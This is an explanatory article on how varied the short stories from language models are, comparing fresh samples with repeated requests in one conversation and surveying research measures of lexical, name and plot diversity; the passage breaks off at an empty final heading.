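# Asking a Language Model for Another Story: Repeated Sampling, Memory Resets and the Variety of AI Fiction

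## Two ways to get a second story from a chatbot

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write a short story in seconds, so people often want more than one. A writer may want a dozen premises to choose between, and a developer may want thousands of stories to train another model. A user can get a second story in two ways. They can ask again in the same conversation, where the first story remains part of the model's input. Or they can send the same request in a new conversation that contains nothing from the first, which produces a fresh sample.

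Either way, the user gets a new text, but not necessarily a different story. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, whose stories for a single prompt varied in surface detail but followed the same narrative course. Lexical diversity is variety in words and phrases, while substantive diversity is variety in plot, setting, characters, theme or form that would lead a reader to count the result as another story. A model can produce plenty of lexical diversity with very little substantive diversity.

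### How a model writes a story

A language model takes in a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. The loop continues until the draw produces a marker for the end. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, write the probability of a complete output y, made of the tokens y₁ to y_d, given a prompt x, as a product:

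p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(y_d | y₁, …, y_d₋₁, x)

Each factor depends on all the tokens before it, so early draws strongly affect the rest of the story. Once the model has named the heroine "Elara", every later token continues a text about Elara. Multiplying the factors gives p(story | prompt), so a model and a prompt together fix a probability for every possible story, though there are too many to list.

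In post-training, the later stage of training, developers turn a next-word predictor into an assistant using example answers, data on which answers people prefer, and reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that score well). Post-training also tends to narrow the range of what the model writes.

The best-known control over the randomness is temperature. The model gives each token a score z, and the software divides that score by the temperature T before converting the scores into probabilities, so a token's probability is proportional to e^(z/T). A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, a lower one shifts probability toward the likeliest tokens, and a higher one spreads it more evenly. At 0 the software always picks the most probable token, which makes the output deterministic, as *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) explains.

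An invented example shows what flattening can do. Suppose the next token is the heroine's name, and the model gives "Elara" 90%, "Lily" 9% and "Mira" 1%. At a temperature of 2, the figures become about 70%, 22% and 7%. "Elara" is still the most likely name, because temperature never changes the order of the candidates. Suppose also that a further 0.1% of the probability is spread evenly over 100,000 tokens that make no sense at that point. At a temperature of 2, these tokens together hold about 88% of the probability, and the story breaks down into nonsense.

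Real distributions are less extreme, but Banayeeanzade and colleagues found a similar shape in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba. A few tokens had most of the probability, and the rest was spread over a long tail that mixed usable tokens with unusable ones. Raising the temperature shifted probability away from the top tokens, and much of it went to tokens that spoiled the text.

How much a higher temperature helps to vary stories seems to depend on the model's post-training. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) tested three versions of the open model OLMo 3 7B, saved at successive stages of post-training. An automated judge compared a reference story with two candidates and picked the one with the closer narrative. When the reference came from the version that had learned only from example answers, the judge picked another story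 by that version over a rival's 99.2% of the time at a temperature of 0.2, and 76.9% at 1.0. Temperature made little difference for the two versions with preference training. The 2025 benchmark also found no systematic effect of temperature on style.

Some recent models remove the temperature setting. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to omit temperature from any request in which the model reasons before it answers, and developers cannot turn off reasoning in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any temperature but the default, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, software that passes requests on to many companies' models. Anyone who wants varied stories from these models has to change the input text.

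### What the model has in its input

That text, called the context, is everything the model receives before it begins to write. In a chatbot it includes instructions from the company, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies. The model does not change between replies. The chatbot sends it the earlier exchange again at every turn, which makes the conversation feel continuous.

Programmers who use a model through an API, the interface by which one program calls another, can see this happen. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each request as "independent and stateless". In its example, a program sends "tell me a joke", adds the reply to a list, adds the line "tell me another", and sends the whole list back. If the program left out the reply, the model would be asked for "another" without seeing the first joke. OpenAI can also store the exchange and link new requests to it, but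 it still bills all the earlier tokens in the chain as input.

Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same default, in which the caller sends the full history each time. A trial feature, message threads, lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation instead, and a thread expires five minutes after its last request. Anthropic adds that the programmer can write the earlier replies in the history instead of using Claude's. The text in the context therefore affects the next story even if the model didn't write that text. In one experiment, Thennal D K and Hatzel used this to show each model other models' stories along with its own.

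The context has a size limit, called the context window, which covers both input and output. Ten short stories fit easily in a current model's window. In a very long session, an app may have to cut or condense the oldest turns, and a story that has been cut can no longer influence the next one.

The two procedures differ in the context the model is given. Let x be the prompt, s₁ the first story and r the new request.

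- A fresh sample: s₂ is a draw from p(story | x).
- Asking again: s₂ is a draw from p(story | x, s₁, r).

Fresh samples are independent. If half of all stories for a prompt feature Elara, the next one has a 50% chance of featuring her, whether or not the last ten did. The model's input contains nothing about its earlier stories, so nothing steers it away from repeating them. Independent samples can therefore be monotonous. Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 kept answering Valparaíso, Chile, when they asked it to name a random city. OpenAI warns developers that GPT-6 Astra "may use recurring phrases across sessions". A person who asks for one story now and then may never notice the repetition. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the website Gwern.net, points out that the loss of variety shows only across a whole body of outputs.

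Asking again changes the distribution, but the formula doesn't determine in which direction. An earlier story in the context might make the next one less similar, especially if r contains a word like "different", or it might equally serve as a pattern to follow. The effect accumulates, because the tenth story depends on all nine before it and on their order. Ten stories from one conversation are therefore a single observation of a chain, rather than ten independent observations of one distribution, as ten fresh samples would be. Another conversation might have produced different stories from the second one on.

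### What counts as a memory reset

A memory reset clears everything the model can see of earlier exchanges before the user asks again. Through an API, a request that contains only the prompt, with no link to a stored conversation, is a reset. In a consumer app, starting a new chat may not be enough.

When ChatGPT's memory is on, it can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Deleting an old chat does not necessarily delete the memories saved from it. Claude's memory is on by default for Free, Pro and Max accounts and carries context into new conversations, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Claude saves topics during a chat, so a new chat opened a minute later may already contain them. Neither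 company gives fiction as an example of what memory keeps, but a saved note that the user enjoys fairy tales could push every later story toward that genre.

Both companies offer a cleaner start. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* describes two modes, and the user must choose one before sending the first message. An unpersonalized temporary chat uses no memory, custom instructions or plugins, while a personalized one can use all three. Neither adds to memory unless the user saves the chat. (OpenAI may still make limited use of earlier conversations for safety in rare, high-risk situations, which a request for a story is unlikely to trigger.) The choice between modes is recent. When OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* introduced memory in February 2024, temporary chats did not use it at all. By 29 August 2026, Notebookcheck, a technology news site, had found the menu with both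 modes on a free account in Germany. Following older instructions that say only "use a temporary chat" therefore no longer guarantees a reset.

Claude's counterpart is the incognito chat. According to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*, it does not use existing memory, but the model still receives custom styles and personal preferences. A preference that stays the same in every chat acts as a fixed addition to the prompt. It changes which stories are likely, but the draws remain independent because it contains no information about the previous story. Memory that updates between stories can break that independence. Someone comparing the two procedures should turn off updating memory and either clear any preferences or keep them constant.

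### Benzon's twenty stories

William Benzon, who had been studying ChatGPT's stories since January 2023, ran an early side-by-side trial of the two procedures on 13 October that year. Using the 25 September version of ChatGPT, he sent the one-word prompt "story" ten times in a single session, and then once in each of ten new sessions. ChatGPT had no saved memories yet, so starting a new session reset its memory. Benzon knew that ChatGPT's replies depend on the whole session so far, and he conjectured in advance that the ten stories from the single session would vary more than those from the separate sessions.

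A quick look at the protagonists supported his guess. Two of the ten stories from the single session had a heroine named Elara, compared with five of the ten from separate sessions. The plots varied little. In 19 of the 20 stories, a protagonist in a magical fairy-tale world goes out to explore, learns something and brings the benefit home to the community. The exception, the sixth story of the single session, has nothing supernatural in it. A girl called Lily meets an artist named Jasper, and the two cover the neighbourhood in chalk drawings and teach others to do the same.

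Benzon called his count of names quick and dirty and said that it needed further analysis. It is weak evidence. Seven of the 20 stories had an Elara, and if those seven had been divided between the two groups by chance, a split at least as uneven as two and five would occur about 35% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided). The same proportions in groups of forty, 8 against 20, would give about 1%. Even the 35% makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, because the test treats all 20 stories as independent, while the ten from the single session were one chain, and a second session might have produced no Elaras, or six.

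The trial also doesn't show the effect of explicitly asking for "another" or a "different" story, as most people do when they want a second one. Benzon only repeated the word "story", so r was the same as x in the notation above, and the model had no instruction to depart from what it had already written. If the names did vary more within the session, only the earlier stories could have caused it.

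The plot result is harder to attribute to chance, though ten fresh samples are few. Ten out of ten stories with the same plot type would be very unlikely if other types made up half of the distribution, but the result is still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with other types making up about a quarter. Benzon was also the only reader, and "goes out, learns, comes home" is broad enough to fit many human stories. He took the pattern to be ChatGPT's prototype of a story, abstracted from all the stories in its training data, but assumed that the later tuning into a chatbot had also had some effect. He could not separate the two influences because he could sample only from the finished chatbot.

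Nine of the ten stories from the single session followed the plot pattern, as did all ten from the separate sessions. So if keeping the earlier stories in view had any effect that morning, it changed the heroine's name but not her errand. Twenty stories are too few to show whether asking again generally works this way, or whether asking for a "different" story changes the plot as well as the name.

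## How sameness between stories is measured

Benzon compared his two sets of stories by counting how many had a heroine named Elara, which is quick but ignores everything else in the story. Researchers have since built some measures that compare wording and others that compare plots. Two stories can look very different by one measure and identical by another.

Three invented plot summaries show the problem:

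- *The Oven*: A baker finds a map in her late father's oven, follows it to a buried chest, and shares the gold with her village.
- *The Loft*: Clearing out his dead aunt's loft, a fisherman discovers directions to hidden treasure, digs up the hoard and divides it among his neighbours.
- *The Chest*: A baker hides a map in her father's chest, sells the gold he buried, and late one night leaves her village.

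*The Oven* and *The Loft* have the same plot, in which someone finds directions among a dead relative's things, digs up treasure and shares it with the community. *The Chest* reuses the baker, the map, the gold and the village, but it is about a theft and an escape.

### Words and phrases

The simplest measures count repeated wording. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and distinct-n is the share of different n-grams in a text or a set of texts:

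distinct-n = number of different n-grams ÷ total number of n-grams

*The Oven* and *The Loft* together contain 44 two-word runs, and no run occurs twice, so distinct-2 is 44/44, or 1. *The Oven* and *The Chest* contain 42, of which 36 are different, which gives 0.86. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, use a related measure that compares the vocabularies of two texts:

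vocabulary diversity = 1 − (number of words in both texts ÷ number of words in either text)

*The Oven* and *The Loft* have only "a", "and", "it", "the" and "to" in common, out of 37 different words. *The Oven* and *The Chest* have 13 in common out of 26.

| Pair | Vocabulary diversity | distinct-2 | Number of plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Oven* and *The Loft* | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1 |
| *The Oven* and *The Chest* | 0.50 | 0.86 | 2 |

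Both lexical measures rank the pairs the wrong way round for a reader who wants a new plot.

Compression also detects repeated wording. A program such as gzip shortens a file by replacing a repeated string with a pointer to its earlier occurrence, so repetitive text shrinks more. Jain and colleagues join two texts end to end and divide the compressed size by the original size. A lower result means more repetition. Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, found that fast compression programs capture much the same information as slower n-gram overlap scores. They recommend reporting compression together with the repetition of long n-grams and Self-BLEU, which measures how much each text's n-grams recur in the rest of the set. These three measures correlate little with one another, so each adds information.

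These measures take little compute and reliably find copied phrases. Their scores depend on length, because common words recur more often in a longer text, so a fair comparison needs stories of similar length. A low score is good evidence of repetition, but stories with a high score may differ only in their wording.

### Embeddings and the problem of style

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector, and gives texts with related content vectors that point in similar directions. The distance between texts a and b is

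d(a, b) = 1 − (e_a · e_b) ÷ (|e_a| |e_b|)

where e_a and e_b are their vectors. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so the distance is 0 when they point the same way. Researchers usually score a set of stories by averaging the distance over all pairs. Unlike a word count, an embedding can register that "gold" and "hoard" are related.

The vector depends on style as well as content. In the class project *Evidence Against LLM Homogenization in Creative Writing*, Ghods, Liu and colleagues argue that changes of style can heavily bias the average distance. Stories with different plots may score as alike if a model writes them all in the same polished voice, while telling one plot first as a fairy tale and then as a police report may increase the distance. Ghods and colleagues compared embeddings of sentences, paragraphs and whole texts, reasoning that a difference in style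 should appear at every scale, so a change from one scale to the next should come from content.

A more direct remedy is to remove the style before computing the vectors. Thennal D K and Hatzel had GPT-5 reduce each story to notes on its abstract theme, events and outcome, and then embedded the notes. Because one model writes all the notes from the same instructions, differences between the original narrators largely disappear. But the method depends on GPT-5 picking out the parts of the story that matter.

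Stories can also become more alike in style while each keeps its own content. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2026, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro to polish texts by people, including 1,000 Reddit stories from before ChatGPT. In one example, a captive strains against leather straps, and the rewrites range from plain to academic without changing what happens. Across the datasets, 87% of the rewrites had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with their originals. The variance of a writing complexity score, which measures how much the texts differ in style, fell by a statistically significant 21–50%. A cosine of 0.95 can mean different things in different embedding models, but the models were only editing, which supports the interpretation that the content survived.

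### Names

Character names are much easier to compare than plots, since two names either match or they don't. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, use the collision probability, which they call the Slop Ratio. If a set of stories has N named characters and the name i occurs c_i times, then

collision probability = Σ c_i(c_i − 1) ÷ N(N − 1)

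The formula gives the chance that two characters drawn at random from the set, without replacement, have the same name. The first character has name i with probability c_i/N, and the second then has the same name with probability (c_i − 1)/(N − 1). The formula multiplies these two probabilities for each name and adds up the results. Ecologists call this Simpson's index, in the version corrected for small samples. It is 0 when all the names differ and 1 when they are all the same.

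In one of Benzon's sets, five of the ten protagonists are named Elara. They contribute 5 × 4 = 20 to the top of the fraction, and the bottom is 10 × 9 = 90, so the collision probability is at least 20/90, or 22%. In another set of ten, two are named Elara, so the probability is at least 2/90, or 2%. Both figures are minimums because other protagonists may share names too. The first set has 2.5 times as many Elaras as the second, but its minimum is ten times as high because the formula counts matching pairs. This makes the formula sensitive to concentration, but also unstable in small sets, where one more Elara changes the result substantially.

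The formula needs no list of clichéd names, so it can still detect repetition after a user bans one. Suppose a user bans "Elara" and the model names five of its ten heroines Lyra instead. The count of Elaras falls to zero, but the collision probability is still at least 20/90. To detect this displacement, Mozo Quesada and colleagues split the sum into two parts. One covers names that made up at least 2% of the model's characters before any intervention, and the other covers all remaining names. If the first part falls and the second rises, the model has replaced one overused name with another.

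Researchers still have to decide what counts as the same name. In their main analysis, Mozo Quesada and colleagues count Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne as different names, though a reader may well notice the second Kaelen. The calculation leaves out unnamed characters, such as "the detective", so it cannot compare *The Oven* with *The Loft*.

Names and wording can also vary separately. When the researchers applied their methods for diversifying names, the average collision probability fell from 7.3% to as little as 0.4%, but distinct-2 stayed within 0.008 of its starting value. Names make up a tiny part of a story's text, so replacing them hardly affects a count of all word pairs. Names and plots can vary separately too, and the researchers note that their embedding results do not establish that the plots became more varied.

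### Echoes of a plot

*Echoes in AI* (Xu, Jojic and colleagues, 2025) measures repetition in the plot itself. The researchers gave GPT-4 the opening of a very short story by Kafka, in which a lost man asks a policeman the way, and collected 100 continuations. In 50 of them, the policeman told the man to take the second left, though the wording varied. In Kafka's ending, the policeman tells him to give up.

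Their Sui Generis score turns such repetition into a number for each part of a story. They first cut the story into segments of about 50 words, or 30 for plot summaries. At each point j, they give a model the first j segments and sample 20 alternative continuations. GPT-4 then answers, for each later segment i and each continuation, whether the continuation contains a similar piece of plot. The instructions tell it to disregard details such as characters' names, specific objects and exact dates. The share of "yes" answers is the echo score, p_ij, and the score for segment i is

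SG_i = −Σ λ^j log p_ij ÷ Σ λ^j, with both sums running from j = 1 to i − 1

Frequent echoes make p_ij large and the score low. The constant λ is 0.9, which gives more weight to echoes that appear after a short opening. If the model produces the same event when given only the first few lines, the event comes from the model's habits and depends little on the story before it.

In one human-written story that Xu and colleagues print, every scored segment gets either 13.82 or 3.00. The formula gives 3.00, or −ln(1/20), when one continuation in 20 echoes the segment at every starting point. The higher score equals −ln(0.000001), where 0.000001 evidently stands in for zero, which has no logarithm. A single echo in 20 therefore lowers a segment's score from 13.82 to 3.00, and a story's average mostly reflects how many of its segments have no echo.

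This also makes the score depend on the number of continuations. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 write a story piece by piece, keeping the highest-scoring of 100 candidates each time. The story scored as well as human writing with 20 continuations per point, but with 100 continuations, which give more chances to find an echo, it scored 6.4 points below the human story for the same prompt.

The score largely ignores wording, as intended. When Llama 3 paraphrased ten human stories, their scores fell by only 4% on average, while their perplexity, which measures how improbable the exact words are to a model, fell by 15%. Scoring a story of ten segments takes 910 calls to a model, and Xu and colleagues put the cost at about $7.

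The score always compares a story with a model's continuations, so a high score for a human story means that the model seldom produces what the human wrote. It doesn't show that human writers differ from one another, which would require comparing their stories with each other.

### Counting different stories

In *NOVELTYBENCH*, a benchmark of 1,100 prompts that allow many good answers, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) try to count how many different outputs a model gives. They treat two outputs as different only if a user who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different names count as one. Under this rule *The Oven* and *The Loft* are probably one story, although a strict reader could object that the characters have changed as well as their names.

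To apply the rule at scale, the researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of outputs by hand and used 1,000 of them to train a classifier, a small model that sorts pairs into "same" and "different". They had found that standard measures of overlap and embedding similarity diverged from human judgment. A program takes the outputs in order and compares each one with a randomly chosen member of every existing group. If the classifier finds a match, the output joins that group, and otherwise it starts a new one. The measure distinct_k, which is unrelated to distinct-n, is the number of groups among k outputs.

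Similar stories don't always form clear groups. Story A may resemble B, and B may resemble C, while A and C have little in common. If the stories arrive in that order, Zhang and colleagues' program counts one group or two, depending on whether it happens to compare C with B or with A. Jain and colleagues avoid this randomness by linking every matching pair and counting the connected clusters, but their method always puts A and C together.

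A second measure, utility_k, takes quality into account:

utility_k = (1 − p) ÷ (1 − p^k) × Σ p^(i−1) × new_i × u_i, with i running from 1 to k

Here u_i is the quality of output i on a scale of 1 to 10, as estimated by a model trained on human preferences, and new_i is 1 if the output starts a new group and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. The patience p is the assumed chance that a user who has read one output will ask for another, which Zhang and colleagues set at 0.8. Later outputs count for less because fewer users get that far. A model that gives the same story of quality 10 ten times scores 2.2 out of 10. Three different stories of quality 8 score 4.4 if they come first, but only 2.8 in positions one, five and ten with repeats between them. The order of fresh samples is random, so its effect on their score averages out over many prompts.

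The reliability of these counts depends on the classifier. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 100 further pairs and report its accuracy as 79% in the main text but 71% in the appendix. Both give an F1 score of 0.811, which combines the share of the classifier's matches that are correct with the share of true matches it finds. If all the figures refer to the same 100 pairs, 79% is probably correct, because an F1 of 0.811 is possible with 21 errors but not with 29.

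Even at 79%, about one comparison in five is wrong, and each new story goes through several. If the errors were independent and equally common in both directions, ten completely different stories would score about 5.5 on average, and ten copies of one story about 2. The actual distortion must be smaller, since real errors probably cluster on borderline pairs and some models score above 5.5. But it still pulls the scores of very varied and very repetitive models toward the middle, so the measure is better for ranking models than for counting exactly how many different stories a user has.

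### Which of two stories is closer?

Thennal D K and Hatzel use triplets, each made up of a reference story and two candidates for the same prompt. Instead of giving a score or a count, annotators pick the candidate closer to the reference. Under the guidelines, they compare the abstract theme, the course of events and the outcome, and ignore style, concrete setting, names, length and level of detail. With *The Oven* as the reference, an annotator should pick *The Loft* over *The Chest*.

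People can judge which of two stories is closer to a third fairly consistently. Two annotators, one in India and one in Nigeria, judged each of 100 triplets and agreed on 86% of them, where chance would give 50%. When the three stories came from three different models, agreement fell to 76%, perhaps because neither candidate was clearly closer. Three automatic methods matched the annotators 77–82% of the time, with the embedded notes on theme, events and outcome at 82%. GPT-5, acting as a judge, reached 81% overall and 93% on the 69 triplets where it reported the highest confidence, but keeping only those triplets also selects the easier cases.

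For references by one writer or model, the selection rate is the share of triplets in which the judge picks a given source's story over a rival's. If the reference is also by that source, a high rate suggests that the source repeats itself, but the rate depends on the rivals as much as on the source.

Suppose human stories are spread evenly around a circle, a model's stories are all at its centre, and the distance between two points represents how different the stories are. If one human story is the reference, another human story is closer to it than the model's stories are only a third of the time. If the model's stories were instead far outside the circle, the other human story would always be closer. The rate would rise from 33% to 100% without any change in the human stories.

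Thennal D K and Hatzel's data show the same effect. In the triplets where GPT-5 was most confident, it picked the second human story over a model's 6.8% of the time when the rivals were leading commercial models, 21.6% when they were mid-sized open models, and 50.0% when they were the small OLMo models. The human stories were the same throughout. A rate of 50% means the judge had no overall preference between the human candidates and their rivals, which could both be close to the reference or both far from it. For the same reason, a model's rate of 90% in one study and 80% in another doesn't show that its stories became more varied, unless the rivals and prompts were the same.

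### Do the measures agree with readers?

Jain and colleagues tested several measures on the same material. They recruited 22 annotators, who each labelled 105 pairs of GPT-4o responses as "same" or "different", 15 from each of seven types of task. Eleven judged whether a user would find the two responses meaningfully different, and the other eleven also received a definition of difference for each type of task. The majority verdicts of the two groups correlated at 0.90, so the definitions had little effect on the verdicts.

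Xu and colleagues ran a smaller check in which four people judged whether 20 pairs of plot segments matched. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with the human verdicts, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. ROUGE-L, which appears only in the second test, scores the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

| Measure | Creative writing, 15 pairs | Plot segments, 20 pairs |
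|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| n-gram diversity | not tested | 0.23 |
| Self-BLEU | not tested | 0.33 |
| ROUGE-L | not tested | 0.46 |
| Vocabulary diversity | 0.70 | not tested |
| Embeddings | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| NoveltyBench classifier | 0.66 | not tested |
| Language model told what to compare | 0.67 to 0.87 | 0.85 |

In both tests, compression did badly and a language model with specific instructions did well. The results in between are harder to interpret. In the first test, embeddings (0.79) beat two of the three language models that served as judges, GPT-4o (0.74) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.67), but not Claude 4 Sonnet (0.87). Across all seven types of task, the judges scored 0.90 to 0.94 and embeddings only 0.78, but much of that gap came from questions with checkable answers. The first test also used only fifteen pairs. A rough 95% interval around its 0.79 for embeddings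 runs from about 0.47 to 0.93, which includes the results for vocabulary diversity, the NoveltyBench classifier and all three judges.

The 0.70 for vocabulary diversity may seem surprisingly good after the example of *The Oven* and *The Loft*, but the choice of pairs likely helped. For two-thirds of them, Jain and colleagues had told GPT-4o to vary elements such as tone, genre and theme, so wording and ideas probably changed together. Word counts work well in that case but fail when only one of the two changes. The measures based on wording did much worse in Xu and colleagues' test, which was specifically about plot.

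Readers don't fully agree with one another. On creative writing, Jain and colleagues' annotators gave matching labels 74% of the time, the lowest figure for any type of task. Xu and colleagues asked four people how surprising they found 159 segments of Llama 3 stories, and the average rating correlated with the Sui Generis score at 0.55. That correlation is moderate, but it is higher than the correlation between each person's ratings and the average of the other three, which ranged from 0.38 to 0.49.

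Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers define a different story. Suppose a model moves *The Oven* to a space station and retells it as a comedy, with the same events and ending. Thennal D K and Hatzel's guidelines exclude setting and style, so their annotators should judge the two versions very similar. Jain and colleagues told their judges to look at creative elements such as tone, genre, point of view and theme, so those judges would probably call the comedy different. A user who is tired of village tales might agree, but would not if they were tired of stories about buried treasure.

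The evidence is also limited to short texts. Xu and colleagues' judges compared short segments, Thennal D K and Hatzel's annotators read stories of roughly 200 to 400 words, and Jain and colleagues chose responses shorter than the median for their type of task (the tasks included riddles and four-line poems). A measure that works on short texts may do worse on stories of several thousand words, where two plots can match for the first half and then diverge.

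## What fresh samples reveal

If half of a model's stories for a prompt are set in a lighthouse, a thousand people who each ask once will get about 500 lighthouse stories. Each person who gets one may find the setting original, because the repetition is visible only across a set of fresh samples.

A short calculation shows how many stories that takes. Suppose a model's stories for one prompt fall into several types, for instance by plot, and type i has probability p_i. Fresh samples are independent, so k of them all miss type i with probability (1 − p_i)^k, and include it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p_i)^k. Adding up these chances gives

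expected number of types in k stories = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^k]

If a model writes five types of story with probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, ten fresh stories will almost certainly include the most common type (0.999), will probably include the next (0.893), and will include each of the three rarest with probability 0.651. These five probabilities add up to 3.85, which is the average number of types that ten stories include, so on average more than one type is missing. The table compares this model with one that uses five types equally often, and with one that uses a single type 90% of the time and four others 2.5% of the time each.

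| Fresh stories | Five equal types | 50%, 20%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 90% and four at 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.68 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 3.36 | 2.87 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 4.46 | 3.85 | 1.89 |
| 50 | 5.00 | 4.98 | 3.87 |

All three models can write the same five types of story. A reader cannot tell the models apart from a single story, but the difference is clear after ten. Fifty stories from the model with the most concentrated output still leave out one type on average.

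### Elias and the lighthouse

The lighthouse example comes from *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026). Hamilton and Mimno wrote five nearly identical requests, such as "Write a story" and "Please tell a story", and sent each one 1,000 times to each of four models: a small OLMo model, GPT-5.4-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They collected 20,000 stories, totaling 12.8 million words.

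Another model, GPT-5.4-nano, then picked out the characters' first names, the settings and the professions. Hamilton and Mimno kept the words that at least half of the models had used, then cut the list to the 11 most common with a statistical procedure that looks for a break in a series. At least one of the 11 appears in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" is in 51.2% of them, "keeper" in 48.1%, "Elias" in 26.5%, "Mara" in 16.7% and "Elara" in 13.1%. The other six words are professions, such as clockmaker, baker and librarian, and each occurs in 1.9% to 6.6% of the stories. Five stories drawn at random would include at least one lighthouse about 97% of the time.

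The 88.3% is hard to interpret on its own, because Hamilton and Mimno chose the 11 words for being common in these same stories. The same procedure would find common words in any collection, including human fiction. But they also checked how often people use the 11 words. In 2,700 English novels from 2007 to 2021, "lighthouse" occurs 5.5 times per million words, compared with 3,005 times per million in the generated stories. "Elias" is about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories. Amateur stories on Reddit had rates similar to the novels'. The lighthouse figure is striking even without a comparison, because half of the generated stories share a very specific setting that nobody asked for.

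Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret", so they probably shared more than a setting. A lighthouse alone wouldn't show this, since one keeper might rescue a ship while another murders an inspector. The next section covers Hamilton and Mimno's search for the words in training data.

Names also recur when the prompt is more detailed. Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave 20 models five pictograms, as an image or as a list in words, to work into each story in order. Without any instructions about names, a model's most common name went to more than a fifth of its named characters on average. The average collision probability was 7.3%, equivalent to a large set of characters sharing about 14 equally common names. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, at 18.8%, used the equivalent of about five names, and GPT-5.4 Nano, at 3.8%, about 26. In the four model families that the researchers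 could test with and without reasoning, the collision probability was 0.1 to 2.6 percentage points higher when the models reasoned before writing.

Hamilton and Mimno sampled only English, but Mozo Quesada and colleagues also asked for stories in Spanish, French and German. Names were most concentrated in English, and the other languages had their own favourites. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the common names in all four, but the lists of the 50 most frequent names in any two languages overlapped by only 9.4% on average (names on both lists divided by names on either). Popularity among real parents doesn't explain the favourites. In the French stories, for example, 16.6% of the characters were named Leo, compared with only 0.7% of the children in the French register.

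### Plots as well as names

Thennal D K and Hatzel compared whole narratives written from 44 prompts on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post a premise and others reply with stories. For each prompt, they took two human stories and had each of ten models write two. The human stories were 200 to 300 words long, had at least 100 upvotes each and were posted within 15 minutes of each other, so the second writer had little chance to react to the first. Combining every reference story with every pair of sources gave 53,240 triplets, each with one reference and two candidates. They then used the embedded plot notes to pick the candidate closer to the reference.

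When the reference was a model's story, a human story was closer to it than another model-written story only 9.2% to 16.8% of the time, depending on which model wrote the reference. When one candidate was a second story by the same model, it was usually chosen, at a rate between 80% and 90% for nearly all of the larger models. The rate was lower, at 73.9%, for Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The lowest rate was 62.6%, for the small OLMo version that had learned only from example answers.

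When the reference was a human story, another person's story was closer to it than a model's story was only 30.8% of the time. This is close to the 33% in the example of human stories spread around a circle with a model's story at its centre. Thennal D K and Hatzel interpret their data similarly, arguing that the leading models converge on a "mean" narrative, which resembles many individual human stories but lacks the differences between them.

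Human annotators produced a similar result on a small scale. When the reference was a human story, they preferred the model's story to the other human story 72.7% of the time, across 11 triplets. When the reference was a model's story, they chose a different model's story over a human one in 91.1% of their judgments, across 28 triplets.

The experiment used only two stories per model and prompt, so it can show that a model stays close to its first story idea, but not how many different ideas it would produce. A selection rate of 85% doesn't mean that 85% of a model's stories have the same plot.

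*PRISM* (2026) presents a method for making samples more varied and illustrates it with a prompt in which a woman looking around her grandmother's attic finds a letter addressed to her in an unfamiliar hand. Ten stories from a conventionally fine-tuned model were all sentimental tales of reunion that differed only in names and pacing. Ten samples with the new method included a family mystery told through letters, a time loop, a detective thriller and a quiet literary piece. The researchers presumably chose an example that makes their method look good, so it illustrates the problem without showing how common it is, but it does show that the prompt allows other plots.

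*Echoes in AI* found similar repetition in older models. GPT-4's 100 continuations of Kafka's story repeated other details besides the second left. The policeman sent the man to the second right in 18 of them, and a bakery served as a landmark in 16, though Kafka mentions no bakery in the opening that GPT-4 received. For their main experiment, Xu and colleagues took 50 human stories from r/WritingPrompts and 50 plot summaries of television episodes from Wikipedia, and had GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B write stories from the same starting points. Human segments had clearly higher Sui Generis scores in both collections.

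The more of a model's story the researchers supplied, the more often new continuations repeated what came next. Continuations of human stories matched the original only occasionally, mostly near the beginning. A model's early choices therefore seem to make the rest of its story more predictable, while human writers soon departed from what a model would write.

*Narrative Flattening* (2026) reports another comparison, by Russell and colleagues (2026), of how humans and AI tell stories. AI stories explained their themes too much and tended to have tidy, single-strand plots. They also showed a narrower range of narrative choices than human stories.

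### How many different outputs in ten?

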